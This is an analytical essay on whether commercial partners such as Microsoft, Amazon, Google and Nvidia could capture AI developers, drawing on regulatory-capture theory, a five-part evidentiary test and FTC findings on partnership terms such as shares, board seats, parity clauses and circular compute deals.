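# Institutional Capture of AI Developers by Commercial Partners: The Concept, the Channels of Influence and the Comparative Cases

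## What does it mean for an institution to be captured?

An institution is captured when its decisions shift lastingly away from its declared public purpose and towards the interests of an outside party. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why government agencies sometimes serve the industries they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Legal scholars now raise a similar worry about the developers of advanced AI, the companies that train large general-purpose models. Several of these developers profess a duty to humanity but depend on investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers that have made no such promise and answer to ordinary shareholders.

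*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three AI developers' stated commitments to humanity. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

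OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has relied most on Microsoft, an investor that also supplies it with compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models). Anthropic, which makes Claude, gets money and compute from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its main partner is its owner. All of these companies rely on chip designers, above all Nvidia. The partners provide capital, hardware and access to customers. In return, they get models that a cloud provider can resell, heavy demand for computing, and a stake in whatever the technology turns out to be worth. Developers still need capital after they succeed. Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months in its registration statement of November 2026, which Lévesque cites.

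Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a conflict built into the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company raises billions from investors who want a profit and then lets a self-appointed group decide how much of that profit to give up. The literature on capture is largely about how, when two such sides disagree, the one with the money and the stronger motive comes to prevail.

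### Regulators and the industries they oversee

The modern theory of capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued against the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and legally enforced prices. Control of entry is usually worth more than cash. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. He argued that refiners sought quotas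 because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas a quota protected existing firms.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers owned trucks and wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. These variables accounted for half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for about a quarter, and road quality had no clear effect. The pattern fits a contest between organised interests, but it is much weaker evidence that any one of them had taken over the legislature.

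Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Later writers attached it, with different meanings. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad sense covers almost all successful lobbying, even when it benefits the public. The narrow sense describes a reversal of roles, but it applies only where one body has formal authority over another. Research on AI policy tends to use a sense between these two. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), for example, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, describe industry co-opting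 a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the most careful definition. Regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the regulated industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The last clause responds to Stigler's followers. Stigler had recommended deducing a law's purpose from its effects, which meant presuming that whoever gained from the law had wanted it. Carpenter and Moss object that a firm can gain from a rule by accident, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the firm too. They quote the economist Roger Noll's observation that every regulation moves income from some people to others, which means that a search for winners will always find some.

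Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the public benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation at all. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rules or completely replaced both the rules and the agency. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, regardless of the officials' motives. In a footnote, they accept the odd consequence that an agency could act entirely in an industry's service and still be only weakly captured, provided the public was better off than it would be without regulation.

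This scale applies fairly well to an AI developer. Capture would be weak if a partner's pressure led the developer to shorten its safety testing, but its public commitments still made it more careful than an ordinary company in its place. Capture would be strong if the commitments no longer restrained the developer and served mainly to reassure the public, since people would then be safer knowing they were dealing with an ordinary company. Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens rules or their enforcement instead of acquiring new rules. The counterpart for a developer would be gradually loosening the limits it had set for itself.

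### Influence without payment or threat

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney predicted that such a body would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of early capture, proves only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. But Olney was describing officials who come to see the world as the industry does, a form of influence distinct from bribes and threats.

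Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared outlook, status and social ties. He was trying to explain why American bank regulators loosened one rule after another to the banks' advantage before the crash of 2008. Many of them seem to have believed that this was good for the country, and respectable economic arguments supported them. Kwak proposes three routes by which an industry can shape such beliefs: people trust those they regard as members of their own group, defer to those of higher standing even when that standing has nothing to do with the question, and listen to those they know.

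Laboratory evidence supports each route. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, though they assigned the label more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak's point about them concerns identification more than greed, because regulators and bankers were often the same people at different stages of a career. He tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to a visitor he took for an official of the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor, who worked for the bank's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

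Scholars dispute how much of this counts as capture. Carpenter and Moss would count a friendly climate of opinion only if firms had deliberately created it for private gain and the public had suffered. Kwak uses the word more loosely because the practical result can be the same, but he concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural influence decided the outcome. Officials always have other reasons for what they believe. Scholars also disagree about what cultural capture is and how it works. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 works and counted seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms. When applied to AI developers, the idea is best treated as a possible explanation of how they come to share a partner's priorities, not as a conclusion to fall back on when evidence of pressure is missing.

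### From a public agency to a private company

Two parts of the theory of regulatory capture do not apply to companies. A regulator has a purpose because a legislature gave it one, and firms try to influence it because it can coerce them. No statute defines OpenAI's purpose, and OpenAI has no authority over Microsoft. Anyone applying the theory to AI developers therefore has to explain where a developer's purpose comes from and why a commercial partner has influence over it.

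In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2013) defines institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence", legal and perhaps even ethical by current standards, that makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve it. He compares this to a magnet placed beside a compass, whose needle still moves freely but no longer points north. "Systemic" means that the influence is regular and predictable, so an occasional lapse doesn't count. "Strategic" means that somebody uses it to bring about the deviation, which rules out laziness. An institution can be corrupt in this sense even if nobody takes a bribe and everyone involved means well.

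The definition covers every institution that has a purpose, and no others. Lessig says one could describe the corruption of the Mafia as readily as that of the Church. He also distinguishes finding corruption from condemning it. The *Washington Post* corrupted the Nixon presidency in this technical sense by weakening it, but hardly anyone thinks the newspaper should have stopped. Likewise, showing that a partner has diverted an AI developer from its declared purpose does not show that the public is worse off, since the purpose may have been foolish or the developer's way of pursuing it dangerous.

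Elsewhere Lessig has used the term "dependence corruption" for the case of American politicians, who, as the University of Chicago Magazine reports, come to govern in line with the few donors whose voices they hear. The general theory of such dependence is older. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that understanding what an organisation does requires finding out who controls the resources it cannot do without. Three things determine how far it depends on a supplier: how important the resource is to its survival, how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it and how they use it, and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere. A university that buys paper from one firm does not depend on that firm in any important sense, because paper is cheap and other firms sell it.

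AI developers depend heavily on their compute suppliers. A developer cannot train a leading model without large amounts of compute, a few companies decide who gets it, and a developer that loses one supplier cannot quickly move to another. Pfeffer and Salancik added that dependence usually runs in both directions, and that power comes from the difference between how much each side depends on the other. A cloud provider with billions of dollars in a developer's shares, and data centres built for the developer's use, would also lose a lot from a quarrel. Developers' managers try to manage their dependence by looking for second suppliers, signing long contracts and bringing in the provider's rivals as investors. Dependence therefore makes a partner able to influence a developer, but it does not show that the partner has done so or that the developer gave way.

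*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies similar reasoning to the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to keep profit-seeking shareholders at a distance, but the chapter argues that pressure comes instead from "superstakeholders". These are suppliers, employees and others who hold large stakes in a company's future profits and whom the company cannot replace. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft and the staff together got him reinstated.

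### Drift, bargaining and changes of mind

That example also shows how easily capture can be confused with related problems. Employees are part of the institution. If OpenAI's staff forced the board to give in because they wanted Altman back or wanted their shares to keep their value, the company may have moved away from its mission without any outside party capturing it. Only the pressure from Microsoft is relevant to capture, and it is hard to separate from the pressure from staff.

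Mission drift is a wider category than capture and covers any movement away from a declared purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one form, amoral drift, which can happen without a scheming partner. For example, a company might forgo some profit to pollute less. A bidder who intends to run it dirtily offers to buy its shares at a higher price. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but knows that one vote will not decide the matter, feels no responsibility for the result, and sells. The directors foresee this, so they adopt the dirty strategy first to keep control. The market as a whole has caused the company to abandon its purpose. Lévesque is alleging drift when she concludes that the leading AI companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Someone alleging capture would have to name the partner, the decision, and the interest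 that the decision served.

A developer is captured when it begins to follow a partner's wishes on questions that its declared purpose was supposed to settle, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, and continues to do so after the particular deal is done. A developer that pays more than it would like for compute, or agrees to sell its models through a partner's cloud, is engaged in ordinary bargaining. Its purpose may be unharmed, and without the deal it might have had no model to develop responsibly. Applying this distinction to a real contract requires standards of proof that a definition cannot supply.

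Founders also change their minds. Elon Musk's company xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for about a year and then gave up that status, as Gadinis (2026) notes in a survey of the companies' legal forms. That fact alone doesn't suggest that a partner influenced the decision. OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes Altman telling employees in May 2025 that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which he presented as a simplification. This may have been his honest view of what the mission now required, a view shaped by years of raising money from people who disliked the old structure, or both. It would help to know whether he would have made the same decision if the partners had been indifferent, but outsiders can seldom answer that with confidence.

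### Does a company have a public purpose to betray?

Some readers will reject the comparison between AI developers and captured regulators. A regulator exercises power on the public's behalf, so it betrays the public when it serves an industry instead. Nobody elected the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, and private investors funded both companies knowing they might lose their money. In the view Milton Friedman made famous, a corporation should pursue profit and leave social goals to others. Investors who gain influence over such a company, these readers would argue, are only recovering what owners normally have.

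Fried and Reiter's work strengthens this objection by treating the guardians of the mission as a source of risk themselves. The guardians chose themselves, and they can spend other people's money on their own idea of what benefits humanity. At Anthropic the guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of investors remove the trust, and they see the danger posed by such guardians as a reason to have one. The switch is a sensible precaution from the investors' side, but anyone worried about capture will see it as a control right held by the people the trust is meant to resist.

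The objection would succeed against a company that had only ever claimed to be a business. These companies claimed to be more than that in documents they chose to sign, and they gained staff, goodwill and legal privileges by doing so. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that, for government agencies, one can infer the public interest from the statutes legislatures have passed and treat capture as a departure from them. A company's charter can serve the same purpose. It records what the company undertook to do, which is enough to identify a deviation even though it does not establish what is good for humanity.

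Charitable status gives the promise more weight. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its 2016 application for tax exemption gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". An organisation that accepts a tax exemption on those terms has received a public benefit in return for its promise. A group of former employees made a related argument in a brief that Lessig filed for them in a federal court in California. They urged the court to take seriously the limits that the original nonprofit form had placed on the company. The brief was advocacy and did not settle the question.

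Becoming a public benefit corporation is a weaker commitment, but one that more companies have been willing to make. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a public benefit named in its charter. In Delaware, they must also consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic has had this form since 2021, and OpenAI's business adopted it in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit parent. The form gives directors legal cover to turn down a profitable course for the sake of the mission. It does little to make them do so, because they have wide discretion in balancing these interests and because in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough holding, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce the duty. If a commercial partner is also a major shareholder, it has the power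 to sue but is the party least likely to want the duty enforced.

The reply is stronger for some developers than for others. It is weakest for Google DeepMind, whose parent is a conventional for-profit corporation and whose mission appears on a web page. A critic can accuse the company of inconsistency but will struggle to identify a legal duty it has broken. Even a binding purpose may be too vague to test. A note on the Lessig Wiki's *Institutional Corruption* page says that Lessig's definition works well where nobody can seriously contest an institution's purpose, and people contest "the benefit of humanity" all the time. A developer can defend nearly any deal by saying that it needs the money to stay at the frontier and that humanity is better off with a careful company there. Narrower commitments are easier to check. For example, OpenAI capped its investors' returns at 100 times their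 investment in 2019, and its move to ordinary stock removed that limit. It would take evidence to establish whether investors insisted on the change.

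## How can capture be told apart from ordinary business influence?

Motives and benefits are easy to find in business, but neither shows who caused a decision. OpenAI's investors, for example, stood to gain from the end of the cap on their returns whether or not they had asked for it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter criticizes several generations of research for matching agencies' decisions to an industry's wishes but rarely showing that capture explained the match.

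Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and to show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Hardly any claim meets this standard. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they consider proof that the industry caused the shift elusive.

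### A five-part test

The test below adapts those three standards to a private company. It combines ideas from the capture literature, chiefly Carpenter's work on detecting capture, and is not an established instrument. A claim of capture must pass all five parts.

| Part | What would satisfy it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer recorded its purpose beforehand | A charter, safety policy or public promise that predates the partner's involvement and is specific enough to break | No such text, or a text that permits the decision |
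| 2. The partner's interest diverged from that purpose | Filings, sales plans or contract terms showing that the partner would gain from a choice the purpose ruled out | Evidence that the partner gained nothing, or that the choice served the purpose equally well |
| 3. The partner had a channel of influence | Board seats, vetoes, control of compute, or letters containing a request or threat | Full records showing that the partner had no contact with the people who decided and no hold over them |
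| 4. The decision moved towards the partner | Dated plans, drafts or minutes from before and after | An unchanged plan, or a change that the partner opposed |
| 5. The decision would not have moved otherwise | Minutes giving the partner's wishes as the reason, similar developers without that partner that held firm, or a reversal once the partner left | The same change at developers without that partner, or a decision that predates the partner's request |

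The date of the recorded purpose matters because developers rewrite their own rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, points out that AI laboratories revise their safety commitments unilaterally and do not have to justify safety decisions to any forum. An analyst should therefore work from an archived copy of the version in force before the partner became involved.

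A partner's interest may diverge from the developer's purpose on some questions and not others. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Anthropic as relying on an investor and computing supplier that mainly wants customers to adopt its cloud and cares less about particular research results. On that account, the supplier's interest could conflict with Anthropic's purpose over when to release a model, but seldom over what to study. A partner's stated values don't settle whether such a conflict exists. Microsoft, for example, says it is committed to AI that is transparent, reliable and worthy of trust, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

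The most common mistake in identifying capture is to treat a channel of influence as capture itself. Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture*, investigated a famous accusation of this kind. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after one of its own trials showed that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks, and politicians and journalists blamed regulators for being too close to the industry. Professor Langman, a member of the committee advising the British regulator, was leading a Merck-funded trial of Vioxx. He left the room when the committee discussed licensing the drug, but in 2001 the chair asked him to stay for a discussion of new safety concerns because he was an expert on such painkillers. He took no part in the decision that followed, and the committee recommended stronger warnings. Langman had a conflict of interest and access to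 the discussion, but the decision went against the company. Heims and Moxon could not rule out that he had some influence, but concluded that it was limited.

Heims and Moxon, like Kwak, would count capture that no company had intended. The five-part test doesn't require proof of intent either, because a partner that controls a developer's compute may never need to ask for anything if executives can guess what it wants. But if there is no request on record, there must be stronger evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different.

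That evidence is the hardest to get. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed why with a mathematical model of a drug regulator. Large, established firms tend to win approval for their drugs faster than small ones, which looks like capture. In the model, no firm has more political influence than any other. The regulator watches the harm that accumulates in a drug's trials:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

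Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. The regulator cannot see μ directly but learns about it by waiting. Approving a dangerous drug would damage its reputation, and an approval is hard to reverse, so it approves only when the benefit exceeds both the expected damage and the value of what it would learn by waiting. It already knows a lot about a firm that has submitted many drugs, so it learns less by waiting and approves that firm's drugs sooner, even if the firm's reputation for safety is below average. Large firms therefore get favourable treatment without anyone lobbying for it. Similarly, a developer might give its main cloud provider early access to a model simply because it knows the provider's engineers and systems best.

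Decisions that stay the same need equally careful interpretation. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to an American workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive through inertia, public support and the difficulty of passing new ones. A developer's exclusive contract with a cloud provider could likewise outlast its usefulness for reasons other than capture, such as inertia.

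*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to testing explanations of single cases, describes four kinds of test. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a "smoking gun" test confirms a hypothesis, while failing one weakens it only somewhat. "Straw-in-the-wind" evidence shifts the balance slightly, and the rare "doubly decisive" kind confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. For capture, whether the partner had a channel of influence is a hoop test, because a partner with no way of affecting a decision cannot have changed it. Most large partners have some channel, so finding one does not establish capture. Meeting minutes showing that executives cut a safety test to keep a supplier happy would be a smoking gun.

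In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends treating these categories as matters of degree and using Bayesian methods, which weigh evidence by how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators find a written request from the partner in 90 per cent of cases where its pressure changed a launch date, and in 60 per cent of cases where it did not, since partners often make requests. Finding a request would then move even odds only to 3 to 2 in favour of influence, while establishing that no request was made would move them to 4 to 1 against. If meeting minutes give the partner's wishes as the reason for the decision in 20 per cent of cases with real pressure and 1 per cent of cases without, finding such minutes would move even odds to 20 to 1 in favour, and not finding them would barely change the odds.

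### Rival explanations

A developer might loosen its commitments because of competition with other developers, the cost of compute, its leaders' ambition or a change of view about risk. Several of these causes can operate at once, alongside capture. For example, a developer may move a launch date both because a competitor is close and because a partner asked. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, points out that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare, although most guidance on testing explanations assumes that they exclude each other. This is a good reason to ask, as Carpenter and Moss do, whether outside pressure caused an appreciable part of a change, rather than all of it.

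If competition drives a developer's decisions, they should follow its rivals' moves, and developers with different partners should make similar concessions at about the same time. Decisions driven by a partner should instead follow that partner's needs, even when no rival is near. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Rivalry produced this behaviour with no investor or supplier in the game. Executives with staff, lawyers and reputations may act differently, but the experiment suggests that corner-cutting alone is weak evidence of capture. OpenAI's charter also warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

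However, competition does not always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides. A developer in the supplier's position could therefore underspend on safety even if no partner wanted it to.

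The cost of compute may push a developer to behave more commercially whoever its backer is. The newsletter Interconnects argued in *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024) that the leading laboratories were coming to resemble ordinary technology companies because their next models required around $100 billion, which only a company that looked normal to investors or already had a technology giant's money could raise. If this is right, replacing one backer with another would change little, since the developer would still need revenue and a conventional share structure. If a partner has captured the developer, the concessions should suit that partner in particular, such as a safety test shortened to fit its product calendar, and should stop when it loses its hold. The two explanations are hard to separate when only a handful of companies can afford to fund the compute and all of them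 want much the same thing. The cost of compute also makes a developer dependent in the first place, so it can contribute to capture as well as being an alternative explanation.

Leaders may want growth, fame or control for their own sake and choose a partner willing to fund it. If so, their plans should predate the partnership, so emails and business plans from before the deal are especially useful evidence. It also helps to look at what happens when the leader and the partner want different things. A leader driven by ambition will fight a partner that tries to limit the company, whereas under capture the partner tends to get its way.

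Developers also learn from experience, and a safety rule that seemed necessary before a model's release may look excessive after a year of use. If the change of view is honest, there should be research or incident reports that predate the decision. The new rule should apply whichever partner benefits, and changes of view should sometimes lead to stricter rules that disadvantage a partner. The Vioxx case shows how hard it can be to tell shared beliefs from influence. British regulators trusted randomised trials more than observational studies, and Merck dismissed the observational studies that pointed to danger on the same grounds. But medical researchers generally regard randomised trials as the best evidence, and the regulators kept examining independent studies, which largely prompted the stronger warnings of 2002. Heims and Moxon attribute the slow response mainly to this shared belief.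 They add that the industry runs most randomised trials, so the belief gave it an advantage without any individual company having to seek one.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer promises in January that outside evaluators will have six weeks to test every new model before release. It expects to finish a model on 20 August and launch it on 1 October. Its main cloud provider, which owns a fifth of its shares, has a customer conference on 10 September. On 4 August an executive at the provider writes to the developer's chief executive, asking for the model to be ready for the conference and mentioning that the two companies still have to settle next year's supply of chips. A week later the chief executive moves the launch to 10 September, which leaves the evaluators three weeks.

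The January promise is a recorded purpose, and the new date breaks it. The provider wanted a launch that the promise ruled out, so their interests diverged. The provider's control of the chips gave it a channel of influence, which it used when it wrote the letter. The launch then moved by three weeks, to the day the provider wanted. Suppose the minutes also show that in July the developer's own sales team asked for a September launch, and the executives refused because of the testing promise. Between that refusal and the decision to move the launch, no competitor announced anything and nobody learned anything new about the model's risks. The provider's request is the only relevant change in that period, so it very probably caused the shift.

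Now suppose that on 6 August a competitor announced a similar model for 12 September. The letter and the broken promise are unchanged, but the chief executive had another reason to hurry, so the provider's influence is now unproven rather than probable. Older records might still settle the question. If the developer had twice brought launches forward when competitors announced similar models, without any request from the provider, competition is the better explanation. If it had ignored several such announcements, the provider's letter looks important again.

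The case would be one of ordinary business influence if the developer had finished the model in July and the evaluators had completed their six weeks before the conference. The provider would still have obtained a convenient launch date, but the launch would have kept the promise.

Even on the original facts, a single shortened test isn't capture, because capture has to last. An accusation of capture would become plausible if the developer also gave each of the next three models only three weeks of testing when the provider had something to sell, and then rewrote its promise to evaluators so that it guaranteed only "reasonable time".

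### Why the known cases mislead

The known cases from other companies and industries are a biased sample for estimating how often dependence ends in capture, because people usually look for capture after something has gone wrong. Most accusations about Vioxx came after the drug was withdrawn, and Heims and Moxon found that critics then played down how uncertain the evidence had been while it was on sale. Heims and Moxon read the documents they studied in chronological order so that knowing the outcome would not affect their judgement.

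Studying only scandals can make capture seem much more common than it is. Suppose 100 firms each depend on a large partner, and 10 of them fall under their partner's control. Eight of those 10 have scandals, and 2 of the other 90 have scandals that look similar. A researcher who studies only the 10 scandals will find capture in 8 of them and may conclude that dependence usually leads to capture, although it did so in only 10 of the 100 firms.

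Secrecy makes the selection of cases more biased. Heims and Moxon analysed 68 documents from drug regulators and their advisers, including some obtained through freedom of information requests, but had no full transcripts of meetings or records of informal conversations. A private developer rarely has to answer such requests, and its contracts with partners are usually confidential, so outsiders learn the terms mainly from lawsuits, official inquiries, leaks and stock-market filings. Lawsuits and leaks tend to follow quarrels, so some of the best-documented partnerships will be those that went badly.

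Refusals leave even less evidence. If a partner asks for an early launch and the developer says no, the model comes out on the planned date and nobody outside notices. Outsiders therefore undercount successful resistance. They may also undercount capture, because a developer that anticipates its partner's wishes never receives a written request that someone could later find. Interviews only partly fill the gap. When Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how industry influences AI policy, the experts identified channels worth investigating, but their answers could not show how often companies had tried those channels and failed.

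A fair sample would start with firms that depended on a partner, whether or not they were later captured. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose including a case in which the outcome did not occur only if it could have occurred. A firm with no outside backer cannot show how firms resist one. The useful comparison is a firm that relied heavily on a partner, faced a real conflict of interest and kept to its purpose. A later methodological appendix, *Appendix F: Negative Case Selection*, notes that the rule suits all-or-nothing theories better than theories about probabilities. Since dependence and capture both come in degrees, the sample should include mildly dependent firms as well as severely dependent ones.

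Researchers would list every major launch and safety-policy revision at each company over a fixed period before checking who benefited. They would count the requests the company refused as well as those it granted. They would also include developers with other partners, or with several, to see how far competition and the cost of compute lead to the same decisions. All this requires access to internal files, and private AI developers have no inspector general. Inspectors general are the American government's internal watchdogs, and Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that they have the investigative tools to trace industry influence over public agencies, though he worried that they were too busy.

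## Through what channels can a partner influence an AI developer?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can demand private companies' internal files, which outsiders rarely see. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions even when it isn't investigating a specific offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC published its findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based largely on nonpublic documents.

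The orders asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, and evidence of how far each company could influence its partner's decisions about launches, prices and staff. They also asked for internal studies of competition, documents about the supply of compute and other inputs, and anything the companies had already told other governments. The companies supplied material until September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out or anonymised much of it, and they often wrote that "at least one partnership" contained a certain right without naming the partnership. Readers therefore cannot tell whether one partner held many of these rights or several partners held a few each.

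### Shares, seats and vetoes

Voting shares let a partner help choose directors and approve or block a merger. Cloud providers have large stakes in developers but fewer votes than those stakes suggest. FTC staff cited press reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, roughly estimated that in March 2026 Microsoft owned about 23 per cent of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank 13, Amazon 6 and Nvidia 4, assuming that everyone paid what they had promised. Together they would hold nearly half the company, but Microsoft and Amazon are rivals in cloud computing and would not readily vote as a bloc. A developer can also give the power to choose directors to somebody else, as OpenAI has done with its nonprofit parent and Anthropic with its trust.

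A director nominated by an investor can vote on the budget and on who runs the company. The law limits this channel, because directors owe their duty to the company and not to whoever nominated them. An observer attends board meetings but has no vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until 2024, and the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at once for more than three years. These positions matter partly because the partner hears about a decision while the board can still change it.

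Contracts can give a partner influence that its shares don't. A consent right lets the partner veto listed actions, such as a sale of the company, while a consultation right only obliges the developer to hear the partner's views before acting. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and that at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Partners had used such rights to differing extents, according to the staff. In 2025, the chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral and received about 11 per cent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records the seat as advisory, so Mistral can ignore ASML's advice, though it may be reluctant to displease its largest new investor.

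Exclusivity clauses stop a developer from dealing with the partner's rivals. Parity clauses, which are milder, require the developer to treat the partner at least as well as it treats others, or itself. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equivalent to those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model through its own service first. One cloud provider described simultaneous availability as its "core ask". Such a clause could interfere with caution, even though it doesn't let the partner decide when a model is ready. A developer that wanted to try a model on its own customers for a month, where it could watch closely for misuse, would have to offer it through the partner's cloud at the same time.

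### Compute, and money that comes back

A compute supplier influences a developer by deciding how many chips the developer gets, when they arrive and what they cost. Developers in the three partnerships received discounts, some much larger than advertised, and engineering help that an ordinary customer might have paid extra for. Switching to another supplier is slow. Amazon and Google design AI chips that they rent out only through their own clouds, so a developer that has written its software for those chips must change both its hardware and its cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and a change to its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later.

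The supplier has less influence over the developer once it has signed a long-term contract to deliver, or once the developer has a second supplier with spare capacity. Suppliers also want particular developers as customers. At least one cloud provider in the FTC study valued its partnership partly for keeping a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

The compute supplier is often also an investor. Bloomberg Tax's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. Suppose a cloud provider buys $4 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer agrees to spend the $4 billion on the provider's computing, which costs $2.4 billion to supply. If that computing capacity would otherwise have stood idle, the shares effectively cost the provider $2.4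 billion, which is all it loses if they become worthless. But the provider gave up the full $4 billion if another customer would have paid that much for the capacity.

FTC staff thought that cloud providers might have used circular spending to limit their possible losses. One company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. As a result, the developer must spend much of the investment on its investor's cloud services and cannot shop around for compute with that money.

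*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as, in effect, the flagship AI products of rival cloud companies, with Microsoft behind OpenAI, and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. The financial mechanism it describes is real, but the two camps have become less distinct. By Siegler's account, Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft and Nvidia have put money into Anthropic. It is harder for any one investor to direct a developer that has investors in both camps.

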